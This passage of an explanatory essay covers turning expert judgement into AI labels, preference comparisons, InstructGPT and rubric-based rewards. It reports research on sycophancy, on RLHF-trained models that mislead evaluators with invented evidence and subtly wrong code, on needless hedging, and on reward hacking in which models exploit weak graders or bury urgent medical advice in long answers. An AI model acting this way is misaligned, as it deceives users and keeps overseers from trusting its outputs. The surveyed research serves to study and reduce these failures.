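In medicine, developers increasingly use language models to turn doctors' written reports into labels. AI-Rx, a healthcare newsletter, describes research in the journal *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence* which found that the resulting errors systematically distort later tests. For example, suppose a rare disease affects 50 of 1,000 patients, and the language model labels 95% of reports correctly, whether or not the patient is ill. It will label about 48 of the ill patients as positive, along with about 48 of the healthy ones. A perfect diagnostic tool would then seem to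 miss half of the patients labelled positive.

### Five tools at one hospital

Even an accurate label leaves out how the expert arrived at it. For *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (2021), Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf studied this problem for 11 months at a large American hospital, where senior radiologists were deciding whether to adopt five AI tools. The tools estimated children's bone age, outlined brain tumours, sorted chest X-rays by urgency, and looked for breast cancer in mammograms and ultrasound images. The researchers observed 31 meetings and carried out 22 interviews.

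The radiologists first looked at the developers' accuracy figures, most of which were above 0.85 on the same scale as the retinopathy scores. They also asked who had supplied the reference labels, and trusted labels from experienced specialists more than those from novices. They then tested each tool at their own hospital, mainly against their colleagues' judgements, and all five did worse than expected. One radiologist said the brain tumour tool's outline included "half the scalp".

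When the researchers looked for reasons, they noticed that the experts who made the labels had worked differently from doctors in practice. To keep the comparison with the software fair, the people labelling mammograms had not been allowed to see the patient's earlier images. Radiologists in practice always compare a new image with earlier ones, and failing to do so counts as malpractice. The ultrasound tool worked from two cropped images and did not use other facts about the patient that doctors consider important.

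Lebovitz and colleagues describe this as the difference between know-what, the conclusion that a label records, and know-how, the practices that make an expert's conclusion trustworthy. An unsure expert can look at old scans, order another test or ask a colleague. A model trained on the conclusions does not learn these practices, and it may not have access to the information they would produce.

The radiologists also began to doubt their own labels. Several standards exist for judging bone age and outlining a tumour, and they give different answers. "I have no idea how good we [experts] are," one radiologist said. For the chest tool, they relabelled an enlarged heart from "abnormal" to "normal", which changed how many patients went to the front of the queue. The right label there depended on how the hospital wanted to use it.

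Despite these doubts, the hospital went on exploring three of the five tools. The radiologists thought their existing way of measuring brain tumours was so poor that almost any tool would improve on it, and the chest tool only changed the order in which doctors read the scans. The radiologists could not justify the risks of the two breast cancer tools.

The study is strong evidence that these labels left out much of what radiologists do, but weaker evidence that this omission caused the poor results. The hospital's patients, equipment and standards may also have differed from the developers', and nobody tested these explanations separately. Missing know-how cannot be the whole explanation, because the developers of both breast cancer tools had used biopsies or later follow-up for at least some of their reference labels.

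### How developers treat experts

Experts could tell developers what their data leaves out, but developers seldom ask them for more than the data itself. For *The Deskilling of Domain Expertise in AI Development*, Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan (2022) interviewed 68 developers building AI for places with few resources. The developers relied on experts such as farmers and radiologists, but treated them mainly as data collectors and gave them standardised, repetitive tasks. When the data was poor, the developers blamed the experts for being lazy, corrupt or unwilling to follow instructions, and tried to discipline them.

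Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan call this deskilling, the term that Braverman's readers used for Taylor's factories. Some bad data may have come from careless work, and low pay can be one reason for that. But a farmer may also ignore an instruction because they know it makes no sense in that field. The developers could not learn this if they treated every departure from instructions as disobedience.

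*What Makes An Expert?* (Díaz and Smith, 2024) reviewed 112 machine learning papers with a phrase such as "domain expert" or "non-expert" in the title. In 51 of them, the authors gave no criteria for who counted as an expert. One paper's "experts in biology" were three graduate students and an undergraduate. Experts most often supplied data or explained facts about their field. Díaz and Smith found only four instances in which experts helped to decide what the system should predict and how people should use it. The review may miss papers that involved experts more deeply without mentioning them in the title.

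When papers did give a basis for expertise, it was usually education or profession, which can exclude people who know more. Díaz and Smith describe a 2019 study in which Desmond Patton and colleagues wanted to find Twitter posts that might lead to offline violence. They compared labels from social work graduate students with labels from members of the community where the posts came from. The community members recognised details of gang interactions that the students missed, even though they had helped to train the students.

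## Learning from preferences, 2017–2024

Preference comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two or more attempts, seem well suited to capturing tacit knowledge because people can often judge work that they could neither do nor describe. A reader may see at once which of two summaries is clearer without being able to write a good one or say what makes it good. A comparison requires only that judgement, whereas annotators must know the answer to label an image, and only someone who can do a task can demonstrate it.

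### A backflip from 900 comparisons

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used comparisons to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip. Nobody could easily demonstrate the movement by working the robot's joints, and it was unclear how to write a formula that would reward it. The researchers instead watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could flip, land upright and flip again.

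The system used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to earn a higher score, called the reward. Usually a programmer writes the rule that sets the reward. Here a second model, the reward model, learned the rule from a person's choices between pairs of clips. The robot practised while the system sent clips to the person and updated the reward model to fit the choices.

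People had to keep supplying comparisons as the robot improved. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start in tests on the video game Pong, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and repeated the same rally endlessly. Ross and Bagnell had reached a similar conclusion in their work on imitation, that a person needs to judge the situations the learner gets itself into.

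Contractors supplied the comparisons for most of the other tasks, spending three to five seconds on each. With 700 comparisons per task, simulated robots did nearly as well as those trained on the true score. These results are weaker evidence about tacit knowledge, because the contractors worked from written criteria. For the one-legged robot's ordinary task, they had to choose the clip in which its centre moved further to the right and settle near-ties by height. The backflip is a better test of whether recognition is enough, although the researchers supplied those comparisons themselves.

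### From choices to a score

A reward model gives every attempt a number, but people supply only choices. Christiano and colleagues linked the two with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

*P*(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

Here *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the rewards of the two attempts. If the rewards are equal, a person should choose A half the time. If A's reward is higher by 1, the probability is 73%, and if it is higher by 2, the probability is 88%. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so adding 10 to every reward doesn't change the probabilities. Chess ratings work similarly, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

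Training uses the same logarithmic error as in the chick-sexing example, with the person's choice as the right answer. If the person picks A and the model had given A a reward 1 higher than B's, the error is 0.31. If the model had given A a reward 1 lower than B's, the error is 1.31, and the training program makes a larger adjustment to raise A's reward and lower B's. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for mistakes by assuming that people choose at random 10% of the time.

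### InstructGPT

OpenAI later applied the method to a language model that had to follow all kinds of instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, started from GPT-3, which had learned to continue text from the internet. It often failed to do what a user asked. They trained its successor, InstructGPT, in three steps:

1. Labellers wrote good answers to requests, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on these demonstrations. This dataset contained about 13,000 requests.
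2. Labellers ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same request. A ranking of four answers contains 6 comparisons, and a ranking of nine contains 36. A reward model learned from rankings for about 33,000 requests.
3. The language model answered requests from a set of about 31,000, and reinforcement learning adjusted it to earn higher rewards. No person judged these answers.

In the third step, the language model could drift towards odd answers that the reward model happened to overrate. The researchers therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the model they had after the first step:

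score = reward − 0.02 × ln(*p*_new / *p*_old)

where *p*_new and *p*_old are the probabilities that the new and old models give to the answer. If training has made an answer 1,000 times as likely, the penalty is 0.02 × 6.9, or about 0.14.

In 85% of comparisons, labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's. On tasks such as summarising, where an answer should use only the information supplied, 21% of InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information, compared with 41% of GPT-3's.

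The judgements came from about 40 contractors whom OpenAI hired through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. They had passed a screening test that measured, among other things, how often they agreed with the researchers' rankings. Of the 19 who answered a survey, most lived in Southeast Asia or the United States, about three-quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a degree. OpenAI generally told the contractors to skip requests outside their expertise, so the comparisons probably contained little specialist knowledge.

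While collecting the training data, Ouyang and his co-authors told labellers to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. They reversed this order for the final evaluation because they cared most about truthfulness and harmlessness. They also answered labellers' questions in a shared chat room. They acknowledge that the model therefore learned their own preferences as well as the labellers'.

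Labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Reward models trained on some labellers' rankings predicted other labellers' choices 69.6% of the time. The models could predict a labeller's choice almost as well as another labeller could, which left little room for improvement unless the labellers became more consistent.

### What a comparison leaves out

A comparison records which answer a person preferred, but not why. OpenAI had told its labellers to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and InstructGPT then hedged even when hedging was unnecessary. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that nobody could accurately predict the result. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the reward model had learned to favour hedging in general. A labeller may have preferred a cautious answer because the facts were unclear, but the ranking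 did not include that reason.

A comparison also does not record how strong the preference was. The Bradley–Terry formula estimates strength from how often people choose one answer over another, which can be misleading. Suppose 95% of raters prefer the answer with the tidier layout. The formula gives the tidier answer a reward advantage of ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.9. Now suppose one of two medical answers recommends a dangerous dose. A fifth of the raters notice and choose the safe answer, and the rest split evenly, so 60% choose it overall. The safe answer's advantage is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.4. The reward model would weight layout about seven times as heavily as the dose.

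The reward model also receives no information about who made each judgement. In the InstructGPT project, usually only one contractor judged each comparison, to save money. A nurse's choice between the medical answers would have counted the same as a novelist's.

People can choose only among the answers they see. A lawyer who compares two poor drafts of a contract clause can say which is less bad, but the choice does not show what a good clause would contain. InstructGPT's developers also dropped ties from the training data, so if the lawyer found both drafts equally unacceptable, the reward model would learn nothing from that judgement.

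### Confidence mistaken for accuracy

People who compare answers quickly may rely on whatever is easiest to see. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of crowdworkers to score models' answers for overall quality and another group to mark specific faults. Refusing a reasonable request lowered an answer's quality score the most, far more than factual errors did.

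The researchers then gave the models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously or authoritatively. They checked a sample of the answers themselves and compared the share they found factually wrong with the share the crowdworkers had marked:

| Tone of the answers | Marked wrong by crowdworkers | Marked wrong by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
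| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Hosking and colleagues counted the most errors in the assertive answers, but the crowdworkers found the fewest there. The researchers had told the crowdworkers to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. But they paid 60p per pair of answers, at a median rate of over £13 an hour, which implies that the crowdworkers typically spent less than three minutes checking each pair for seven kinds of fault. The researchers' own markings are not a neutral standard, since they knew what they were testing, but that seems unlikely to explain the large gap for assertive answers.

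### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to seek approval in unwanted ways, especially by agreeing with a user who is wrong. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in all five AI assistants they tested. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Anthropic's Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

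"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" analysed 15,000 comparisons that crowdworkers had made for Anthropic, to see whether human preferences encourage sycophancy. A language model compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or better matched the user's views. Matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people had chosen. The effect was modest, as no single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also tended to prefer truthful answers.

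Sharma and his co-authors wrote or generated answers to users who believed one of 266 misconceptions. Some answers corrected the user and explained why, while sycophantic ones agreed persuasively. Crowdworkers usually preferred the corrections, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot. The reward model behind Claude 2, trained on a mixture of human and AI judgements, scored the sycophantic answer higher in 45% of the hardest cases.

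When Claude 2 was trained with reinforcement learning on such a reward model, only some forms of sycophancy increased, and the model was already sycophantic when that stage began. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) cites other evidence that preference training can strengthen some forms, but notes that there was still no complete explanation of how biased comparisons lead to a biased model.

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that no amount of preference data can fix the problem. It claims that a choice between two answers discards most of what the person values but still captures agreement with the user, because agreement is easy to see. Its account of what a forced choice loses is plausible, but newer data do not support such a general conclusion.

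*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, Meta, October 2026) separated appropriate agreement from inappropriate agreement. In the Anthropic data, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the other in 35.5% of comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was often largest where the user was right. The gap was 8.6 points in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare two models' answers, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries.

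The datasets differed most when users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters. Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, whereas Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. People voting for the answer they like may judge differently from people taking part in a project about values. The measurements depend on a language model's grading, although it matched the majority of human graders on 92% of a test sample. Human comparisons can therefore reward flattery, but how much depends on who is comparing and what question they are asked.

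### Does training teach models to mislead their judges?

A reward model that overrates confident or agreeable answers could do more than preserve people's mistakes. Reinforcement learning searches for high rewards, so it might find new ways to look right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with questions about long stories and with programming problems. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method used for InstructGPT.)

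For the story questions, the model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Evaluators, who could read the story, then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The model was trained separately with two reward models, one trained on human evaluations of such arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. Training barely improved the model's accuracy, but the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the other. The trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less often.

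For programming, the researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model. They had noticed that evaluators typically checked a program with two or three simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. Evaluators with ten minutes per program accepted 47.9% of the trained model's wrong programs, up from 29.6% before training. These programs were harder to read and often passed the evaluators' own tests. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's, so they had not become lazier.

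In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the experiment's code. The code cut the stories so short that the model could not have worked out the answer to about 86% to 88% of the questions, and the reward models did not see the stories at all. Training could therefore hardly teach the language model to answer correctly, though it could still make its answers more convincing.

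A rerun of the Chatbot Arena version used the full stories and a newer language model that could read them. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. With the same model and the stories cut again, accuracy stayed close to the level of guessing, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The human evaluation and the other two experiments were not repeated.

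*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of this critique, includes a reply from the original researchers, who stood by their conclusion. They answered that popular training software often truncates texts, and that they had deliberately withheld the stories from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long document.

The critique makes the story results poor evidence about ordinary preference training, in which developers would try to give both models the information they need. They are still evidence of what happens when a judge lacks that information. The programming result has held up better. About 30% of the problem descriptions were also cut short, but the critics wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the effect. Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness, and those models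 became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often when they were wrong.

### Why more comparisons do not solve it

If raters cannot tell a correct answer from a wrong one, they choose each about half the time, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives both the same reward. If they choose the answer that sounds more confident, that answer gets the higher reward, whether or not it is right. Collecting more comparisons from similar raters measures this preference more precisely but does not correct it, just as extra votes did not correct ImageNet's ferret labels.

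When people oversee a model by comparing its answers, they can steer it away from an error only if somebody notices the error. A contract lawyer might reject a draft because it puts no limit on the client's liability, but most raters would probably prefer whichever draft reads more smoothly. A reward model trained on those raters' choices learns what makes a contract seem good to people who do not draft contracts.

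Sharma and colleagues instructed a model to be sycophantic, had it write 4,096 answers about each of a set of misconceptions, and kept the answer that Claude 2's reward model scored highest. For the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the answers kept were sycophantic. Choosing a truthful answer whenever one was available would have lowered this to about 25%, so the reward model often scored a sycophantic answer above a truthful one.

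A reward model can partly overcome this limit by applying what it learns from errors raters catch to similar errors they miss. InstructGPT made things up about half as often as GPT-3, even though its labellers must have overlooked some fabrications. But this works only if raters notice that kind of error at least sometimes. If only a specialist would ever see it, generalists' comparisons contain no examples to learn from.

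### Experts, critics and written principles

The simplest remedy is to use better judges. Hosking and his co-authors found many errors that crowdworkers had missed, and suggested using trained and properly motivated annotators. The retina specialists' discussions of eye photographs are further evidence that careful experts can recover what a quick vote misses. But expertise does not help much without time. Wen's evaluators were experienced in Python, but after ten minutes they still accepted almost half of the trained model's wrong programs.

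Another approach uses models to help the judge. William Saunders and others at OpenAI reported in 2022 that critiques written by a model helped people find flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed. Akbir Khan and others found in 2024 that judges reached more truthful answers when two models argued opposite sides of a question. These results support using models as critics, but Wen and colleagues point out that most such methods had not been tested on subtle, misleading errors. A critic can also miss the same errors as the model it criticises.

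Developers can also write down what a good answer should do and let an AI model make the comparisons. Anthropic published one such method, Constitutional AI, in 2022. When it trained Claude 2, people judged answers for helpfulness and an AI judged them for harmlessness. Even a brief written instruction can improve an AI judge. When Sharma and his co-authors began each conversation with a request for truthful answers, Claude 2's reward model chose fewer sycophantic answers, though it still did much worse than an ideal judge.

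Written principles can introduce bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had an AI judge turn values such as supportiveness and social harmony into grading criteria, then trained a small language model on its grades. Criteria that emphasised these values led to inappropriate agreement 2.95 percentage points more often than criteria that played them down. The researchers had deliberately looked for values likely to cause this, so the result shows only that it can happen. Someone who writes "be supportive" still relies on the judge to identify when support means telling a person that they are wrong.

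### Human comparisons in 2026

Developers now use comparisons made by AI judges as well as by people, and published research does not establish how much each contributes to the leading companies' newest models. Human comparisons are still the direct evidence of what people prefer, which matters most for questions of taste, tone and values that have no answer to check. Researchers are still trying to collect better ones. Annotators for Community Alignment chose among four answers instead of two, and were recruited in several countries to capture a wider range of values.

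Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend recruiting more representative annotators and checking, before training, whether a dataset rewards agreement where correction is needed. Such checks matter for feedback from a product's users as well as from paid raters. Chandna and colleagues criticise Wen's experiment but accept that training on users' feedback has already led deployed systems to mislead people. A user who approves an answer may be the person least able to see what is wrong with it, because they asked the question without knowing the answer.

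## Expert standards written as rubrics, 2023–2026

A model can learn to program by trial and error without anyone judging its work, because a computer can run each program and check the output. A legal memo or a diagnosis cannot be checked this way, so AI companies have gone back to asking experts to put their knowledge into words, the step that had been the bottleneck for expert systems. 科技迷M (2026), in *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), reports that these companies have spent billions of dollars paying professionals to define good work in writing.

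These professionals write rubrics, which require less of an expert than MYCIN's rules did. A rule had to specify how the program should reach an answer, while a criterion only has to describe something that a good answer contains or avoids. The criterion is also applied by a language model, which has some of the skill at following written instructions that computers lacked in the 1980s.

### From a lawyer's standards to a reward

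Suppose a data company asks a contract lawyer to write a task. The lawyer attaches a supplier's draft contract and requests a new liability clause that protects the supplier. Some projects want only tasks that current models get wrong, so the lawyer tries the request on a model first. Its clause reads smoothly but leaves the supplier's liability unlimited. The lawyer then writes an ideal clause and a list of criteria:

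| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Limits the supplier's total liability | +5 |
| Excludes the customer's lost profits | +3 |
| Uses the contract's own defined terms | +2 |
| Cites a law that does not exist | −4 |

A second lawyer reviews the list and may ask for "a realistic amount", because the first criterion would accept a limit of one dollar, which no customer would agree to. Real projects work in much the same way. Workers at the data company Mercor told 科技迷M that they spent hours on each task, writing the ideal answer first and then the criteria, before other workers checked the result. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes legal rubrics that one group of legal experts wrote and another reviewed. Those rubrics also subtract points for invented facts and irrelevant material.

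Next, the model in training writes its own clause. Another model, the grader, reads the clause and answers yes or no to each criterion. The usual rule for turning these answers into a score is

score = (points earned − penalties) / (all the positive points available)

with anything below zero counting as zero. A clause that meets the first and third criteria but cites an imaginary law scores (5 + 2 − 4) / (5 + 3 + 2), or 3 out of 10. Reinforcement learning uses this 0.3 as the reward. The model typically writes several answers to each task, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely.

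Other scoring rules give the same clause a different score. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, count an avoided penalty as points earned, so the clause would get 7 points out of 14, or 0.5. If the lawyer had made all three positive criteria compulsory, the clause would score 0.

### HealthBench

OpenAI published HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, in 2025. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians across 60 countries, and it contains 5,000 conversations. TechRound reports that it has 48,562 criteria, each worth up to 10 points or carrying a penalty. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 grades the answers.

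OpenAI checked the grader against physicians on 34 "consensus" criteria that recur across many conversations, such as whether an answer states clearly that the user needs emergency care. It measured agreement with macro-F1, which averages how accurately a grader identifies the criteria an answer meets and those it does not, and has a maximum of 1. GPT-4.1 scored 0.71. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports 0.67 for physicians measured against each other and 0.70 for Google's Gemma-4-31B, so a model grader agrees with a physician about as well as another physician does.

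That is a modest standard, since the physicians often disagreed. The check also left out the criteria that physicians wrote for a single conversation, which are the great majority. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applied 41,180 of HealthBench's criteria to Google's AI-written answers, and 85% of those criteria belonged to only one conversation. Gemma graded more leniently than GPT-4.1 on these criteria and more strictly on the consensus criteria, so scores from different graders are not comparable.

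Scores rose quickly at first. OpenAI reported 32.0% for GPT-4o and 67.2% for the reasoning version of GPT-5. On a subset of 1,000 harder conversations, the same models scored 0% and 46.2%. In November 2026, the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) reported scores on the harder subset of 41.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32.0% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, neither of which is its maker's newest model. These later scores include a correction for long answers, and the models answered without extended reasoning, so the lower figures do not show a decline.

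A follow-up test, HealthBench Professional, covers work that clinicians do themselves, such as documentation and research. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports a score of 59.0 for GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's workspace for clinicians and 43.7 for doctors, who had unlimited time and web access. OpenAI deliberately included many hard cases, but a score below half marks is still low for a test that doctors helped to build. The doctors may have worked less thoroughly than the model, or left out things that a grader rewards but a colleague would not miss.

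### GDPval

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers a much wider range of work, with 1,320 tasks across 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks based on their own work, and at least three people reviewed each one. A typical task includes reference files and takes an expert about seven hours.

Patwardhan and colleagues used expert comparisons, not rubrics, for their main score. Professionals from the same occupation compared unlabelled work by models and people, taking over an hour on average per comparison. They agreed with one another 71% of the time, and an automatic grader that OpenAI trained to make the same choices agreed with them 66% of the time. When other experts reassessed tasks that GPT-5 had lost to a person, about 23% of their ratings favoured GPT-5's work.

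At first the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, equalled or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. Aigazine later reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, which newer models have since replaced. The scores overstate the models' ability in one respect, because each request gives the context that a professional would normally have to find out. GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut the requests to 42% of their length. They also excluded tasks that need extensive tacit knowledge or communication with other people.

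*Joules-to-GDP* (2026) describes 83 additional tasks, each with a rubric, covering 36 occupations beyond GDPval's 44. The tasks take an expert a median of 4 hours, compared with 2.3 hours for GDPval's public tasks.

### KWBench and the problem nobody mentioned

*KWBench* (Maloo, 2026) tests whether models can work out what the problem is without a hint, which can be the hardest part of a job. One of its 223 tasks asks for a performance improvement plan for a senior engineer whose behaviour has driven three colleagues to quit. The file shows that he once sued an employer for wrongful termination and that he is the only person who understands three critical systems. An experienced manager would see that the plan may become evidence in court, which makes a goal such as "take part in code reviews" a mistake, because the engineer can argue that his colleagues refused to cooperate. Every leading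 model Maloo tested wrote a conventional plan and scored zero.

The criteria came from practitioners' accounts of what they would notice first and what mistakes they would expect. At least three language models drafted criteria from these accounts, and Maloo chose among them. The practitioners checked that the scenarios were realistic, hard enough and true to how an experienced person would reason. Maloo argues that people can agree more easily on a dangerous mistake than on an ideal answer. This seems right, although one person still made the final choice of criteria.

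Each task has 15 criteria, five of them mandatory. An answer that fails any of the five scores zero. One that meets all five scores at least 0.4, and the other ten criteria determine the rest of its score. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, meeting all the mandatory criteria on 27.9% of tasks. Answers that scored zero still met about half of the other criteria. The models that gave them could also explain the relevant idea, such as a banker's interest in recommending a deal, when asked directly, but failed to identify it as relevant to the case. This resembles Ryle's distinction between knowing that and knowing how.

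Without such a gate, an average score can make poor work look half finished. In AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects, Claude Fable 5 met a larger share of the criteria than any other model, but The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that it met every criterion on only 3% of tasks. Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* reports that the same model met 56.4% of the criteria on a typical attempt, while no model fully solved more than 21.5% of the tasks, even with eight tries at each. For the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, people instead compared whole projects with a professional's work and judged that Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of them.

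These tests cover only a small part of the economy. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* compares 29 benchmarks, not all of them based on rubrics, with the US government's list of occupations and the tasks in each. It counts a task as covered if at least five benchmark questions match it. By that measure, the benchmarks cover 924 of 18,797 tasks, or 5%, and 208 of 923 occupations have at least one covered task. The benchmarks often include lawyers' work but hardly ever include the work of legal secretaries and court clerks.

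Mercor sells the kind of data that would fill these gaps. Its method tends to undercount because it left out benchmarks that models have already mastered and limited the number of benchmarks for each group of occupations. A language model did the matching. The exact figures are therefore provisional, but a better count is unlikely to raise the share from 5% to more than half of the work that people do.

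### Training on rubrics

Rubrics can be used to train models as well as to score them. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a small open model on about 20,000 medical questions. For each question, a stronger model used a reference answer to write 7 to 20 criteria, each marked as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The model trained on these criteria scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench than one trained on a judge's plain rating from 1 to 10. Using the same general criteria for every question, such as "the response is concise", worked less well.

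In another experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others, which allowed them to compare several ways of using expertise:

| What the model learned from | Score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| A judge's rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| A judge's rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics a model wrote without reference answers | 32.0% |
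| Rubrics physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubrics a model wrote from reference answers | 35.9% |

Rubrics did much better than demonstrations, but the test itself consists of rubrics, which favours a model trained on them. More surprisingly, the last two rows show that physicians' own criteria worked no better than criteria a model derived from a good answer. If that holds generally, experts could supply answers and let a model write the criteria. Yang and colleagues doubt that it holds in law, where experts dispute what the reference answer should be.

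Later work has extended the method. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes research in which combining rubrics for open questions with automatic checks for questions with a definite answer produced better results than using either alone. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports large gains in writing but serious harm in medicine. In writing, rubric training raised a small model's test score from 49.2 to 64.6, and two judges that saw no rubric preferred the trained model's work almost every time.

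### Higher scores, worse answers

In the medical experiment, the score on HealthBench's criteria for individual conversations, which resemble those used in training, rose from 26.6 to 32.1. The score on the consensus criteria, which physicians wrote and which played no part in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

After training, the model's answers were four times as long. It replied to the message "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, including one that prohibits burying advice to seek care in text. In another case, the instruction to call an ambulance came more than 2,000 characters into the answer.

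*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes much of the harm to adding up points across criteria. In the contract example, a clause that leaves liability unlimited but meets the other two positive criteria scores 5 out of 10, even though the purpose of the task was to limit liability. A model in training will learn to earn whichever points are easiest. The researchers showed this by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. That drop was no larger than the change of about 1 point from rewording an answer without changing its meaning.

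One remedy is to group criteria so that an answer earns points only if it meets all of them, which can make improvement on the harder skill worth more. Suppose a medical rubric has two equally weighted criteria, and the model gets the urgency of a case right 20% of the time and mentions fluids 90% of the time. If the points are simply added, an improvement of ten percentage points on either criterion raises the expected score by 0.05. If both criteria must be met and the two are independent, the expected score is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. Getting the urgency right 30% of the time then raises it by 0.09, whereas mentioning fluids every time raises it by only 0.02.

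Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered a third of the loss. A fuller version, which also cancels a group's points for faults such as delaying urgent care, brought the consensus score back to 36.8 and raised the other score to 35.0. The consensus score was still far below the untrained model's 54.1, although the untrained model earned its score partly by giving cautious answers that missed most of the other requirements. A model graded all the answers, so the experiment cannot show how clinicians would have judged them.

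Mahmoud and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, distinguished two ways rubric training goes wrong, one of which is that the model learns to exploit the grader's mistakes. They trained models with a weaker grader and compared its judgments with those of three of the strongest models available. Among the medical criteria that the weaker grader had newly marked as met, the share that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a better grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. The weaker grader's typical errors were accepting half of a two-part requirement or giving credit for something the answer only implied.

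Developers can watch for this kind of failure. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes grading the same answers every 20 training steps with both the training grader and a stronger one from another model family, to see whether the gap between their scores grows. Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no second grader. They showed the model the rubric, had it write answers, and measured how likely it would have been to write them without seeing the rubric. When that likelihood stopped rising, the model's work had usually stopped improving too.

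The other problem is that training can improve a model's answers by the rubric's standards while making them worse in other ways, even when the grader applies the rubric well. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three strong models compare a trained medical model with the original. The three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they did not. On seven-point scales, training had improved completeness by 1.07 but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

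About 90% of the points in these rubrics rewarded an answer for including something, and under 9% depended on the answer being correct or leaving something out. An expert can list the facts an answer needs, but can hardly list every way it might mislead or ramble. An automatic system produced most of the rubrics in this experiment, which may explain some of the imbalance. The HealthBench physicians' rubrics were less skewed, but 76% of their points still rewarded inclusion. The researchers did not test whether changing the balance would fix the problem.

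### Lawyers' criteria and lawyers' verdicts

All those judges were models. Yang and colleagues instead asked 51 practising lawyers to assess answers to 30 legal tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had written the answers for each task under instructions to be excellent, good or intermediate in six respects, including precision, judgement and nuance. For some tasks, the lawyers scored the answers with a rubric. For others, they chose the better answer from each pair.

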